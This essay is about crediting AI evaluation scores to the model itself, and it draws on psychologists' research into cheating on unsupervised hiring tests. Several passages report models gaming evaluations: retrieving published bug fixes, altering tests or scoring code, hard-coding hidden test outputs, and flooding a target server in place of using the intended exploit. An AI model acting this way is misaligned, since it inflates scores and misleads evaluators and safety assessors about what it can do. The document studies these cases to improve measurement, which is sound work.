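# Attributing AI Evaluation Scores to the Model: Ruling Out Scaffolds, Leaked Answers and Human Help

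## What a test score is taken to show, and what unsupervised testing taught psychologists

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, and a marking procedure decides which of them it has solved. The score is the share solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and governments use them to judge whether a system has become dangerous. Evaluators never test the model, meaning the trained network, by itself. Software passes it the task and carries out its commands, people set up that software, and the answers may be in its training data or available through a web search. Most readers still take the score as a fact about the model alone, but anyone who wants to credit the score to the model has to rule out these other causes. Psychologists met much the same problem in the early 2000s, when employers put their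 hiring tests online and let applicants take them at home, unsupervised.

### One score and its possible causes

Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic that newer models have since overtaken, scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Jain reported the score in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software. Jain ran the model at its "Max" effort setting. Anthropic says Claude thinks more often and more deeply at higher effort settings.

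A fixed set of tasks like this is called a benchmark. The Pro version follows the pattern of the original SWE-bench, in which each task is a bug that somebody reported in a public software project and programmers later fixed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the procedure. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. It does not see the tests that will decide the result, and it passes only if the changed code passes all of them. Those tests are the grader, the part of an evaluation that marks the work. In other evaluations the grader is a human expert or a second model with a marking scheme.

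A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a bug, it must also open files and run programs, which it does through a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. A tool is a function, such as a command line or a web search, that the model can invoke by writing a request. Many authors call the scaffold a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both words, and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The transcript is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and their results.

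A score of 87.1% suggests that the model worked out what was wrong and repaired it, and to a large extent it probably did. Jain also tested the model in what this field might call a sealed run, with the internet closed off and the projects' stored history removed, and it still scored 73.0%. In the open run, where both were available, the model could also use look-up, which means obtaining a task's existing solution during the test. An automated reviewer read the transcripts and judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved the fix. Those solutions account for roughly 55 of the 87 points, but sealing the run lowered the score by only 14. If the reviewer was right, the model could solve most of those tasks without the published fix. Score inflation, the part of a score that would vanish if the test-taker had only the resources the test meant to allow, can therefore be much smaller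 than the rate of cheating.

Sealing a run does not rule out training exposure, in which the tasks or their answers were in the model's training data. The bugs and fixes in SWE-bench are public, and models are trained on public code. ddxgz, in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic acknowledged that its screens for memorization had flagged some SWE-bench problems for the earlier Opus 4.7. Anthropic added that the model's lead over its predecessor held when those problems were excluded, which supports the comparison but leaves the absolute score in doubt.

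Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, so the same network has three scores on one benchmark. Differences in scaffold, in effort setting and in what the model could reach may each explain part of the spread, but a reader cannot tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort they put into prompts, tools and scaffolds to bring out what a model can do. Some models need more of it than others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with a harness of helpful tools, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone.

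People may also have contributed to the score. Outside help means task-specific information, choices or corrections that a person types in during the run or writes into the scaffold beforehand. Jain mentions none in the Cursor runs, but readers can't tell from a percentage whether there was any.

The grader can also reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. OpenAI found tests in the original SWE-bench so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which announces a competing benchmark, argues that incomplete tests let wrong solutions pass. Faults in the surrounding software can also make a model look more improved than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from an Anthropic engineer in which a newer model had started capping the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to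 avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer fixed the defect, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared.

How much any of this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) adopt the definition of validity in the American professional standards for testing: the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. A test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The 87.1% is decent evidence that Opus 4.8, with a web connection, can close public bugs that someone has already fixed. It is poor evidence that the model would repair 87% of comparable bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which is what a buyer or a safety assessor wants to know. Psychologists call this problem construct-irrelevant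 variance, meaning that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the "construct", the ability the test is meant to measure.

### Hiring tests without a supervisor

An unproctored test is one that people take without a supervisor (a proctor), usually over the internet. *Unproctored Internet Testing* (McCloy, 2008) explains why employers wanted such tests. People could apply at any hour without having to travel, and employers no longer had to hire and train proctors or buy test computers. At the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, whose online test McCloy helped to develop, applications rose from 25,000 in 1999 to more than 500,000 in 2007, and the company expected to give about 10,000 fewer supervised paper tests in 2008 in Japan alone. The practice spread, and *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications* (Aguado, Vidal and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2015 global survey in which 40%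 of the companies with computerized tests used only unproctored ones.

The Australian Psychological Society's *Online psychological testing* summarizes four modes of test supervision that the psychologist Dave Bartram proposed in 2001. In "open" mode, nobody identifies or supervises the test-taker. In "controlled" mode, the test-taker's identity is on file, but there is still no supervisor. "Supervised" mode adds a human proctor, and "managed" mode adds a dedicated test centre where staff control the whole environment. Unproctored hiring tests fall under the open and controlled modes.

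Aguado and colleagues name the obvious ways to cheat at home: using forbidden materials, getting help with the answers, and having someone of higher ability take the test instead. Applicants can also learn the items beforehand, and internet delivery makes this easier because early applicants can pass questions on to later ones. Tippins and colleagues, a panel of experts who published an influential article on unproctored hiring tests in 2006, wrote in a passage McCloy quotes that any internet test that gives everyone the same items "is asking to be compromised". They wanted the items in random order at the very least, and preferably a fresh sample from a large pool for each applicant. According to *Detecting Cheating Methods on Unproctored Internet Tests* (Sanz, Luzardo and colleagues, 2020), the 2006 article also implied that the number of cheats depends above all on how much candidates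 think they stand to gain, and it treated an unsupervised score as necessary but not sufficient for hiring someone.

A score from an unsupervised test is not sufficient without a supervised check. The British Psychological Society's *International Guidelines on Computer-Based and Internet Delivered Testing* (2006), which the society's testing centre produced with the International Test Commission, made this check the professional norm. Under guideline 45.3, which McCloy quotes, when the stakes are moderate or high and people take the test at their own convenience in insecure places, those who reach the qualifying score should have to confirm it in a supervised test.

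The employer gives every candidate the unsupervised test and drops those who score below the cut. The rest take a verification test, which is a short supervised retest on a parallel form, meaning different items that measure the same ability at the same difficulty. If the two results agree within the margin of error, the employer keeps the unsupervised score because, as Sanz and colleagues note, the longer test estimates ability more precisely. If they don't agree, the candidate takes a longer supervised test. This procedure can greatly reduce the number of supervised tests. At the Spanish company that Aguado and colleagues studied, 3,486 people took an unsupervised English test and only 954 went on to the supervised one.

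Not everyone accepted the arrangement. McCloy reports several objections from the psychologist Kenneth Pearlman, among them that candidates would take a retest as a sign that the employer does not trust the first result, and that cheating would leave the employer with a smaller but no better pool of applicants. The objection about the pool is harder to answer, because a supervised second stage can catch a cheat who got through but cannot bring back an honest candidate who narrowly missed a cutoff score that cheats had pushed up. At the other extreme, some practitioners held that hiring a few cheats costs less than measuring everyone accurately. That may be sensible for a company filling thousands of posts, where the mistakes average out, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one particular model is safe to release.

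### Human cheating and its AI counterparts

The 2022 guidelines list seven kinds of cheating that threaten a score, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, gathered several examples in late 2025. The least familiar is the counterpart to a stand-in, who takes the test in someone else's place. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, such as one about cyberattacks, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, so it isn't deceptive, but it does affect scores. According to Digital Applied's (2026) guide to the model's technical documentation, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, switched to Opus 4.8 partway.

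| Human test-taker | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the items beforehand | Training exposure | Anthropic's screens flagged SWE-bench problems that Opus 4.7 may have memorized |
| Searches for answers or uses other forbidden aids | Look-up on the internet | In 57% of the attempts that Jain examined, Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web |
| Copies from another test-taker | Look-up in leftover files | In 9% of attempts, Opus 4.8 took the original programmers' fix from the project's stored history |
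| Has a helper in the room | Outside help | A person gives a hint, or writes advice on specific tasks into the scaffold |
| Sends a stand-in | A different model answers | Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5 after a safety filter intervenes |
| Tampers with the test software or stored results | The model alters the grader | The evaluation group METR saw models modify tests or scoring code, as NIST reports |
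| Manipulates the rules | The model exploits a loophole in the task | An agent obtained hidden tests and hard-coded the error text they checked for |

The table has no row for the scaffold because it is usually a legitimate part of the test. The nearest equivalent in human testing is equipment. According to the 2022 guidelines, a mathematics test taken on a desktop computer partly measures skill with desktop computers. That is a minor problem for most applicants, but a model cannot attempt a SWE-bench task at all without a scaffold.

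### Where the comparison fails

An evaluator can start identical copies of a model, change one condition and see what happens to the score, as Jain did with open and sealed runs. Psychologists have no method this direct, because taking a test changes the applicant. Outsiders can also repeat a model's result. A public leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.0% on the Terminal-Bench-Science benchmark, and Anthropic got 29.0% with its own setup, a difference well within the noise. But easy repetition also tempts evaluators to count the best of many attempts, a temptation that rarely arises in hiring tests. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task that the model solves half the time, ten attempts raise that chance to 99.9%. Evaluators report this quantity openly as "pass@k", and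 it is a fair measure where one good answer is enough, but comparing it with a rival's single-attempt score is badly misleading.

The other advantage evaluators have over employers is the transcript. Employers have to infer cheating from a gap between two scores or from odd response times, and McCloy concedes that such evidence is only suggestive. An evaluator can read the command a model used to download the answer. However, a model that recalls a fix from training runs no command to fetch it, and a person who helps outside the scaffold may leave no trace in the transcript.

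Earlier exposure to the answers is easier to deal with in people than in models. Testing an applicant in a supervised room rules out search engines, helpers and stand-ins, and a new set of items then deals with leaked questions. The equivalent for a model is a sealed run, which removes only what the model could reach during the test. Whatever the model absorbed in training stays in the network, and no evaluator can reliably take it out. So even the 73.0% that Opus 4.8 scored with the internet closed off may include fixes it remembered from training. New tasks help, as they do with people, but only until they enter the training data too.

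The word "cheating" fits a model less well than an applicant. An applicant who searches for the answers knowingly breaks a rule, but a model may have had internet access and no instruction against using it. NIST holds that, for measurement, evaluators can set aside the model's intent, because a solution that violates the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement whatever the model understood.

A job applicant who cheats can get the job, but the customers and publicity from a model's inflated score go to the developer or whoever else submitted the result. If cheating depends on perceived gain, as the 2006 panel thought, then the party to watch is whoever runs the test, often the developer. A developer that tests its own model is working in something like Bartram's controlled mode, with a known test-taker and no outside supervisor. Honesty agreements and warnings of a retest, which Sanz and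 colleagues describe as deterrents for candidates, would have to apply to the company. On tests of dangerous capabilities, the developer may instead want a low score, because it makes a release easier to defend. Some developers do report results against their own interest. Cursor's model Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro once Jain sealed the run, the largest drop in the study, and Jain wrote that Cursor does not treat the higher figure as reliable. The same post recommends Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, which outsiders are less able to check because it draws on code that is not public.

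## How much human scores rise without supervision

Psychologists estimate score inflation in people by comparing supervised scores with unsupervised ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 109 such comparisons from 49 studies with 100,434 participants. On average, scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). The interval describes uncertainty about the average gap, so the gap for a single study or person can lie far outside it.

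A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. Researchers subtract the supervised mean from the unsupervised mean and divide by the standard deviation, which lets them combine results from tests marked on different scales. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations is 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average unsupervised test-taker does better than about 58% of the supervised group. This difference is small in the middle of the range but matters more at a high cutoff. If 10% of candidates would pass under supervision, about 14% would pass if everyone's score rose by 0.20 standard deviations.

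Some of the gap may not come from cheating. According to *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025), Steger and colleagues also proposed that people feel less anxious when nobody is watching. If a nervous applicant does better at home without cheating, that part of the gap isn't score inflation, and the supervised score may be the less accurate of the two.

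### Searchable answers, stakes and countermeasures

Steger and colleagues checked four features of the tests that might explain why some gaps were larger: how easily people could find the answers online, how much depended on the result, whether the testers had taken measures against cheating, and whether the test was on paper or on a computer. Only the first made a significant difference, and the gap was smaller when the answers were hard to find online.

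Scherrer and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment that supports the same conclusion. Karim and colleagues randomly assigned 295 people to take tests with or without a video recording. The unrecorded group scored higher only where the answers were searchable. Because assignment was random, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the result.

The meta-analysis's results on stakes and countermeasures are easy to overinterpret, because it compared different studies, and high-stakes studies differ from low-stakes ones in more than the stakes. That calls for caution about the claim in *Caught in the Act* (Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm, 2020) that cheating is a serious threat whatever the stakes and whatever testers do to prevent it. All four high-stakes studies of intelligence tests that Scherrer and colleagues list used reasoning problems, which are hard to look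 up. If high stakes and hard-to-find answers tend to go together, each can mask the other's effect. One study in the same review (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did find that unsupervised students scored higher than supervised ones when the stakes were high and lower when they were low.

In a randomized experiment with Chinese university students, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that a reminder about academic integrity before the exam significantly reduced cheating, with or without a supervisor. They also found more cheating with a supervisor than without one, which surprised the reviewers and is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the experiment.

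### Tests on which people gained little or nothing

Nye, Do and colleagues (2008), in *Two-step testing in employee selection*, studied 856 job applicants from nine European countries who took a test of perceptual speed, first unsupervised and then in a parallel version under supervision. Scores rose by 0.29 standard deviations on the supervised test, according to Glaze (2009), in *The Magnitude and Extent of Malfeasance on Unproctored Internet–Based Tests*. If the applicants had cheated on the first test, their scores should have fallen.

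People usually do better on a second attempt, however, and this practice effect can hide inflation. When the supervised test comes second,

change in score = practice gain − inflation in the first score.

Glaze cites a meta-analysis in which people retaking ability tests in real selection settings gained 0.27 standard deviations on average. With that figure, the equation gives an inflation of roughly zero for Nye's applicants. This estimate depends on the assumed practice gain, however. If practice actually raised these applicants' scores by 0.40, the estimate would have missed an inflation of 0.11. A similar problem seems to have affected research on whether people do better when tested alone or in a group. *Setting Doesn't Matter Much*, a meta-analysis, found an advantage of 0.19 standard deviations for individual testing in studies that compared different people. Across all studies, the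 advantage was only 0.085 and not statistically significant, probably because practice blurred the comparison when the same people sat both tests.

Glaze tried to separate practice from cheating by comparing people whose first test had different stakes. All had taken a fast online ability test, 120 questions in 20 minutes, and took it again at least a year later as research volunteers, unsupervised both times. Those who first took it as job applicants gained 0.36 standard deviations, while those who first took it as existing employees, with little reason to cheat, gained 0.57. Cheating by some applicants on the first test could explain their smaller gain, but there were only 44 employees and the difference was not statistically significant.

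For 7.8% of the volunteers, the second score was below the first by more than the margin Glaze allowed for measurement error. Glaze treats this figure as the upper limit on the share of cheats. The true limit may be higher, since practice could have raised some cheats' second scores enough to hide the drop. Also, only 296 of the 9,426 people Glaze invited took the second test, and Glaze concedes that those who had cheated were probably less likely to volunteer.

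Both tests were speeded, meaning that the time limit is part of the difficulty. Test-takers who look something up lose time that honest ones spend on the next question. Glaze points out that a time limit does little against a stand-in or someone who has already seen the questions.

Retesting only high scorers can create the appearance of inflation, whereas practice hides it. Employers usually retest only the people who passed, and some of those passed partly through luck. Suppose two honest sittings of a test correlate at 0.80 and the people who passed averaged one standard deviation above the mean. On a retest, they will average about 0.80 standard deviations above it, before any practice gain. This drop of 0.20, which involves no cheating, is as large as the average gap that Steger and colleagues found. Any study that follows up only successful candidates, such as the Spanish study of 954,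 has to allow for this effect.

Scherrer and colleagues avoided both problems in their own experiment by testing each person once. They recruited 226 people in Germany through a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned those willing to be filmed to take an intelligence test with webcam recording (74 people) or without it (75 people). Another 77 people, who had refused to be filmed, also took the test unrecorded. The test covered reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and divergent thinking, which is the ability to come up with many original ideas.

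Supervision made no significant difference overall. The recorded group did slightly better than both other groups in reasoning and processing speed and slightly worse in memory, where it is easy to cheat by taking notes. Divergent thinking was the only individual ability with a significant difference, with the recorded group scoring higher than the people who had refused the camera. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that being watched may have made people concentrate harder. Payment did not depend on performance, so unwatched participants had little reason to make an effort, let alone cheat. Low effort at home lowers unsupervised scores and can cancel out inflation from cheating.

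The groups were also small, with about 75 people in each, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two of them is roughly 0.32 standard deviations. A real gap of 0.20 would reach significance only about one time in four. The experiment therefore can't rule out the average that Steger and colleagues found, but it doesn't support the idea that people cheat heavily on reasoning tests when little is at stake. The recordings showed 3 of the 74 people (4%) cheating, for example by photographing the screen or writing notes. However, all 74 knew they were on camera, and the camera could not record what was on their screens.

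### Inflated levels and distorted rankings

An average gap does not show whether everyone gained a little or a few people gained a lot. In the invented example below, five candidates take a test, and we know each candidate's supervised score on it.

| Candidate | Supervised | Everyone gains 6 points | Only D cheats and gains 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| B | 74 | 80 | 74 |
| C | 68 | 74 | 68 |
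| D | 62 | 68 | 92 |
| E | 56 | 62 | 56 |
| Average | 68 | 74 | 74 |

The average rises by 6 points whether everyone gains equally or only D cheats. If everyone gains equally, the order stays the same, and an employer with two jobs to fill still hires A and B. If only D cheats, D moves from fourth place to first and is hired instead of B. The correlation between supervised and unsupervised scores is 1 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

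Equal gains are harmless only when the scores are used to rank people. With a fixed pass mark of 70, two candidates pass under supervision and three pass in either of the inflated cases. A safety assessor who asks whether an AI model has reached a dangerous level of ability is also applying a pass mark, so inflated scores would mislead the assessor even if every model's score rose by the same amount.

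Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, argue that students' rank order is what matters in a university course, because a lecturer can correct an inflated average by moving the grade boundaries. In spring 2020, students at a large university in the American Midwest sat supervised exams in the first half of term and, after the first COVID-19 lockdown began, unsupervised online exams in the second. Across 18 courses and nearly 2,000 students, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.59.

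Even two supervised exams would not correlate perfectly, since the second half of a course covers different material. Chan and Ahn therefore collected results from ordinary terms in nine of the courses, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two halves. Comparing only those nine courses narrowed the difference to 0.63 against 0.74, which was no longer statistically significant. So the unsupervised exams ranked students much as supervised ones would have, though somewhat less accurately. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, about half of the top tenth in one exam are also in the top tenth in the other when the correlation is 0.74, and about four in ten when it is 0.59.

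In a preprint of their meta-analysis, Steger and colleagues reported almost the same correlation, 0.58, from five studies with 1,280 participants, and took it as a sign of considerable changes in rank. The two readings are easier to reconcile when each correlation is compared with the one expected under supervision. Chan and Ahn's exams covered different material, so 0.59 was not far below the expected 0.74. Two sittings of the same kind of ability test usually agree more closely, with an average correlation of 0.82 in the retesting research that Glaze cites, so 0.58 is well below what supervised testing would have given. With so few studies, the true figure is uncertain, and the meta-analysis gave an interval of 0.38 to 0.78.

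Chan and Ahn reasoned that weak students have the most to gain from cheating, so cheating should have lifted the bottom of the class closer to the middle. They found no sign of this and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. However, their test would miss cheating spread evenly across the class, which would keep the overall pattern linear and only weaken the correlation. The correlation was weaker than in ordinary terms, though lockdown stress and the sudden change in teaching could also have weakened it. All of these exams predate ChatGPT, which Chan and Ahn acknowledge can answer essay questions almost indistinguishably from a person.

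The average gap on a test is the share of people who cheat multiplied by the average amount they gain, if everyone else's score stays the same. An average gap of 0.20 standard deviations could mean that everybody gained 0.20, or that one person in five gained a full standard deviation. In the second case, if cheating is unrelated to ability and scores follow a bell curve, cheaters make up just over half of the top tenth, the group an employer would most like to hire.

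Employers may still get better candidates from unsupervised online tests, even if some applicants cheat. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports an argument by the researchers Landers and Sackett about an employer who wants to interview ten people. If testing online raises the number of applicants from 20 to 50, the employer can interview the top fifth instead of the top half. A cheat who belongs at the 62nd percentile but scores at the 82nd is still better than the weakest people the employer would have interviewed from the smaller pool. The argument depends on online testing attracting many more applicants.

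How much a cheat can gain on any test depends largely on how easily test-takers can find the answers, and this is the best supported of the findings. The stakes probably affect how many people try to cheat, although the pooled evidence does not show it. Whether test-takers keep the same ranking depends on who cheats. All of these can change over time. *Learning to cheat* (Chen, Azad and colleagues, 2020) compared supervised and unsupervised exams taken by the same 510 students, and Scherrer and colleagues report that both the number of cheats and the benefit they got from cheating grew over the semester. An estimate of inflation made early in a test's life may therefore be too low later. The human average of 0.20 does not indicate how much AI models' scores are inflated, but the distinction between equal and unequal gains applies to models too. Sealing the run lowered Composer 2.5's score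 by more points than Opus 4.8's, so no single correction would fit every model's open score.

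## Deciding what the score should be credited to

For some purposes an open score needs no correction. A company choosing a coding assistant with web search wants to know how well the assistant works with web search, and a sealed run would test it without. An evaluator's first task, before running the test, is therefore to write down the claim that the score has to support.

An evaluator who waits for the results before defining what a test measures can pick whichever claim suits the score. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, announced draft guidance that puts defining the objective before running the test and analysing the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the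 European Union cooperate on AI testing, gives similar advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

### Four claims and their resources

Most scores support one of four claims. The same resource can be part of what one claim measures and contamination for another.

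| Claim | Part of what is measured | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| The model with a fixed plain scaffold | The network and a few standard tools, with the same budget and number of attempts for every model | Prompts tuned for one model, extra attempts, a second model that steps in, human help |
| The model at its best with any scaffold | Tuned prompts, special tools, several copies working together, repeated attempts, a large budget | Hints or solutions for the test tasks, whether a person gives them or writes them into the scaffold |
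| A product as sold | Everything the customer gets, including web search, safety filters and substitute models | Settings or staff help that customers don't get |
| A person working with the model | The person's questions, choices and corrections | Help from other people, and skill the person would have shown without the model |

Training exposure and look-up contaminate all four whenever the claim is about tasks that nobody has solved yet.

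Evaluators can make a plain-scaffold claim when comparing models and a best-performance claim when asking what a determined user could get a model to do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to mark every model's answers the same way but standardize prompts and settings only as strictly as the goal requires. A score from a prompt that works badly for a model is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. Evaluators who revise prompts between runs should record each change and its effect.

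The research group Epoch AI kept the two claims separate when it tested models on unsolved mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Every model had one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied scaffolds, which brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch reported the five solutions separately and kept 3% as the score. The 3% supports a fixed-scaffold claim, although this scaffold is not especially plain, since it lets the model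 delegate work to copies of itself and keep notes. The five solutions come closer to the model's best, but they are only a minimum, because the model might solve more with another scaffold.

A claim about a product should cover whatever the customer receives. When Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, its answers therefore belong in the product's score, but they distort a score meant to describe the Fable 5 network.

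A claim about a person working with a model needs a comparison with people working without it, because a skilled person may have succeeded anyway. Evaluators call this comparison a human uplift study. It measures how much the AI improves people's performance over what they could already do, for example by searching the internet.

It isn't always obvious where the person's contribution ends. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an Erdős problem in January 2026. They had learned to prompt the model as if a problem were easier than it was. Price also routinely pasted each proposed solution into a fresh chat for checking, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. AI companies have written software that automates this checking loop. When the software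 runs the loop, it is part of the scaffold and counts towards the model's best performance. When Price runs it by hand, he also decides which drafts to keep and when to stop, and those decisions are outside help unless the claim is about Price and the model together.

### Search as a skill and as a leak

Finding and reading the right sources is much of the ability tested in a research task, but when a task is built from a bug that has already been fixed, a web search can return the answer. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 model, working on SWE-bench Verified, had downloaded newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair and read the fix there. A programmer facing a new bug has no newer version to consult. CAISI's criterion is whether the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the real situation the test imitates.

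That criterion can distinguish between two searches within the same benchmark. Cybench consists of past hacking competitions in which competitors have to find a secret string of text. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* treats consulting FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, as legitimate during a code-breaking challenge. Downloading another competitor's write-up that contains the secret string is a leak.

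In October 2025, people at OpenAI presented a successful literature search as a mathematical discovery. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős problems as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil later deleted the post.

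A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Sellke and Weil, gave a fuller account. For every problem the website listed as open, the researchers gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten. "Open" on the website meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution and failed to find one.

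Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". The prompts don't support that. GPT-5 returned references because the researchers had asked for them, and the claim of originality came from the announcement. The searches were also difficult. One problem came from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. The solution to another was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The ten solutions are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 with web access could find forgotten mathematics, but no evidence that it could solve open problems.

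Reading the prompts is enough to settle that case. Attribution is harder when a model produces a proof and cites nothing. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 a coding theory question that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it gave them an elegant, correct proof of a lower bound. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof online nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro again in a fresh chat, it named Alon's paper.

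Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) separated such cases when sorting their results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems listed as open, and it correctly answered the intended question for 13.

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| The system found a published solution | 5 |
| The system worked out a solution, and people later found one in the literature | 3 |
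| The system solved all or part of the problem, apparently for the first time | 5 |

The team once counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched the literature. For the three rediscoveries, the team read the system's reasoning records to make sure that it had not copied the published solution directly. They could not rule out that it had absorbed the solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

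False claims of novelty continued for a while. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. But AI has since solved problems that were still open. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. Mathematicians had written many papers on that problem, so an overlooked solution is very unlikely.

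### Three definitions of cheating

Evaluators usually call a forbidden shortcut "cheating", but they disagree about which shortcuts qualify. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, base their definition on the evaluator's intent. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, so that the measurement is no longer valid.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit or should not permit. By this definition, every model AISI checked attempted to cheat at least some of the time.

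Terminal-Bench distinguishes between the model and whoever submits the result. If a model passes by exploiting a loophole, without showing the ability under test, Terminal-Bench calls this "reward hacking" and scores the attempt zero. A submitter who alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information is "cheating", and the organizers then take down the whole submission.

These definitions disagree about a case from CVE-Bench, a hacking test that CAISI uses. The model has to attack a server through a known flaw in its software, and CAISI's original instructions allowed it to use only the information and files provided. Suppose the model downloads the software's public source code to study it. Under CAISI's definition this isn't cheating, because CAISI considers the download reasonable and human researchers often do the same. Under AISI's definition it would be cheating, because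 the rules explicitly prohibit it, although the part of the definition about shortcuts leaves some room for argument. Under Terminal-Bench's standard the result would be valid, since the model still has to find a way to exploit the flaw and no submitter has interfered.

The definitions differ in the opposite direction on something GPT-4o actually did on the same benchmark. The task was to make a server unresponsive by exploiting the flaw, but GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. CAISI counts this as cheating, and by Terminal-Bench's definition it is reward hacking. But the instructions did not yet require the model to use the flaw, so under AISI's definition the answer depends on whether flooding a server the model was supposed to attack is out of scope.

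Terminal-Bench's distinction is hard to apply when the scaffold takes the shortcut. An agent called ForgeCode fetched solutions from the internet and saved them in its own instruction file. The organizers gave those attempts zero, the penalty for reward hacking, even though a submitter is responsible for the scaffold.

CAISI's definition is the most useful for crediting a score because it is based directly on whether the score still measures the intended ability. Its weakness is that outsiders can't inspect what an evaluator intended. Unless the intention was written down beforehand, an evaluator could decide after seeing the results that a shortcut had been acceptable all along. AISI's definition is easier for outsiders to apply, and it is better suited to judging whether a model stays within its limits. Terminal-Bench's distinction helps evaluators decide how many attempts to throw out,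 since a model's exploit invalidates one attempt but a submitter's interference casts doubt on all of them.

Better rules remove much of the disagreement. CAISI rewrote its instructions to permit downloading the source code, forbid looking up further details of the flaw, and require the model to use the flaw. Under those rules, all three definitions allow the download and reject the flooding attack. Clear rules also make comparisons fairer because loopholes put models that follow the intent of the instructions at a disadvantage, as NIST points out.

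### Does a model have a capacity of its own?

Some critics would object to crediting a score to the model at all. A network can attempt these tasks only through a scaffold, so it may make no sense to ask what the network can do alone.

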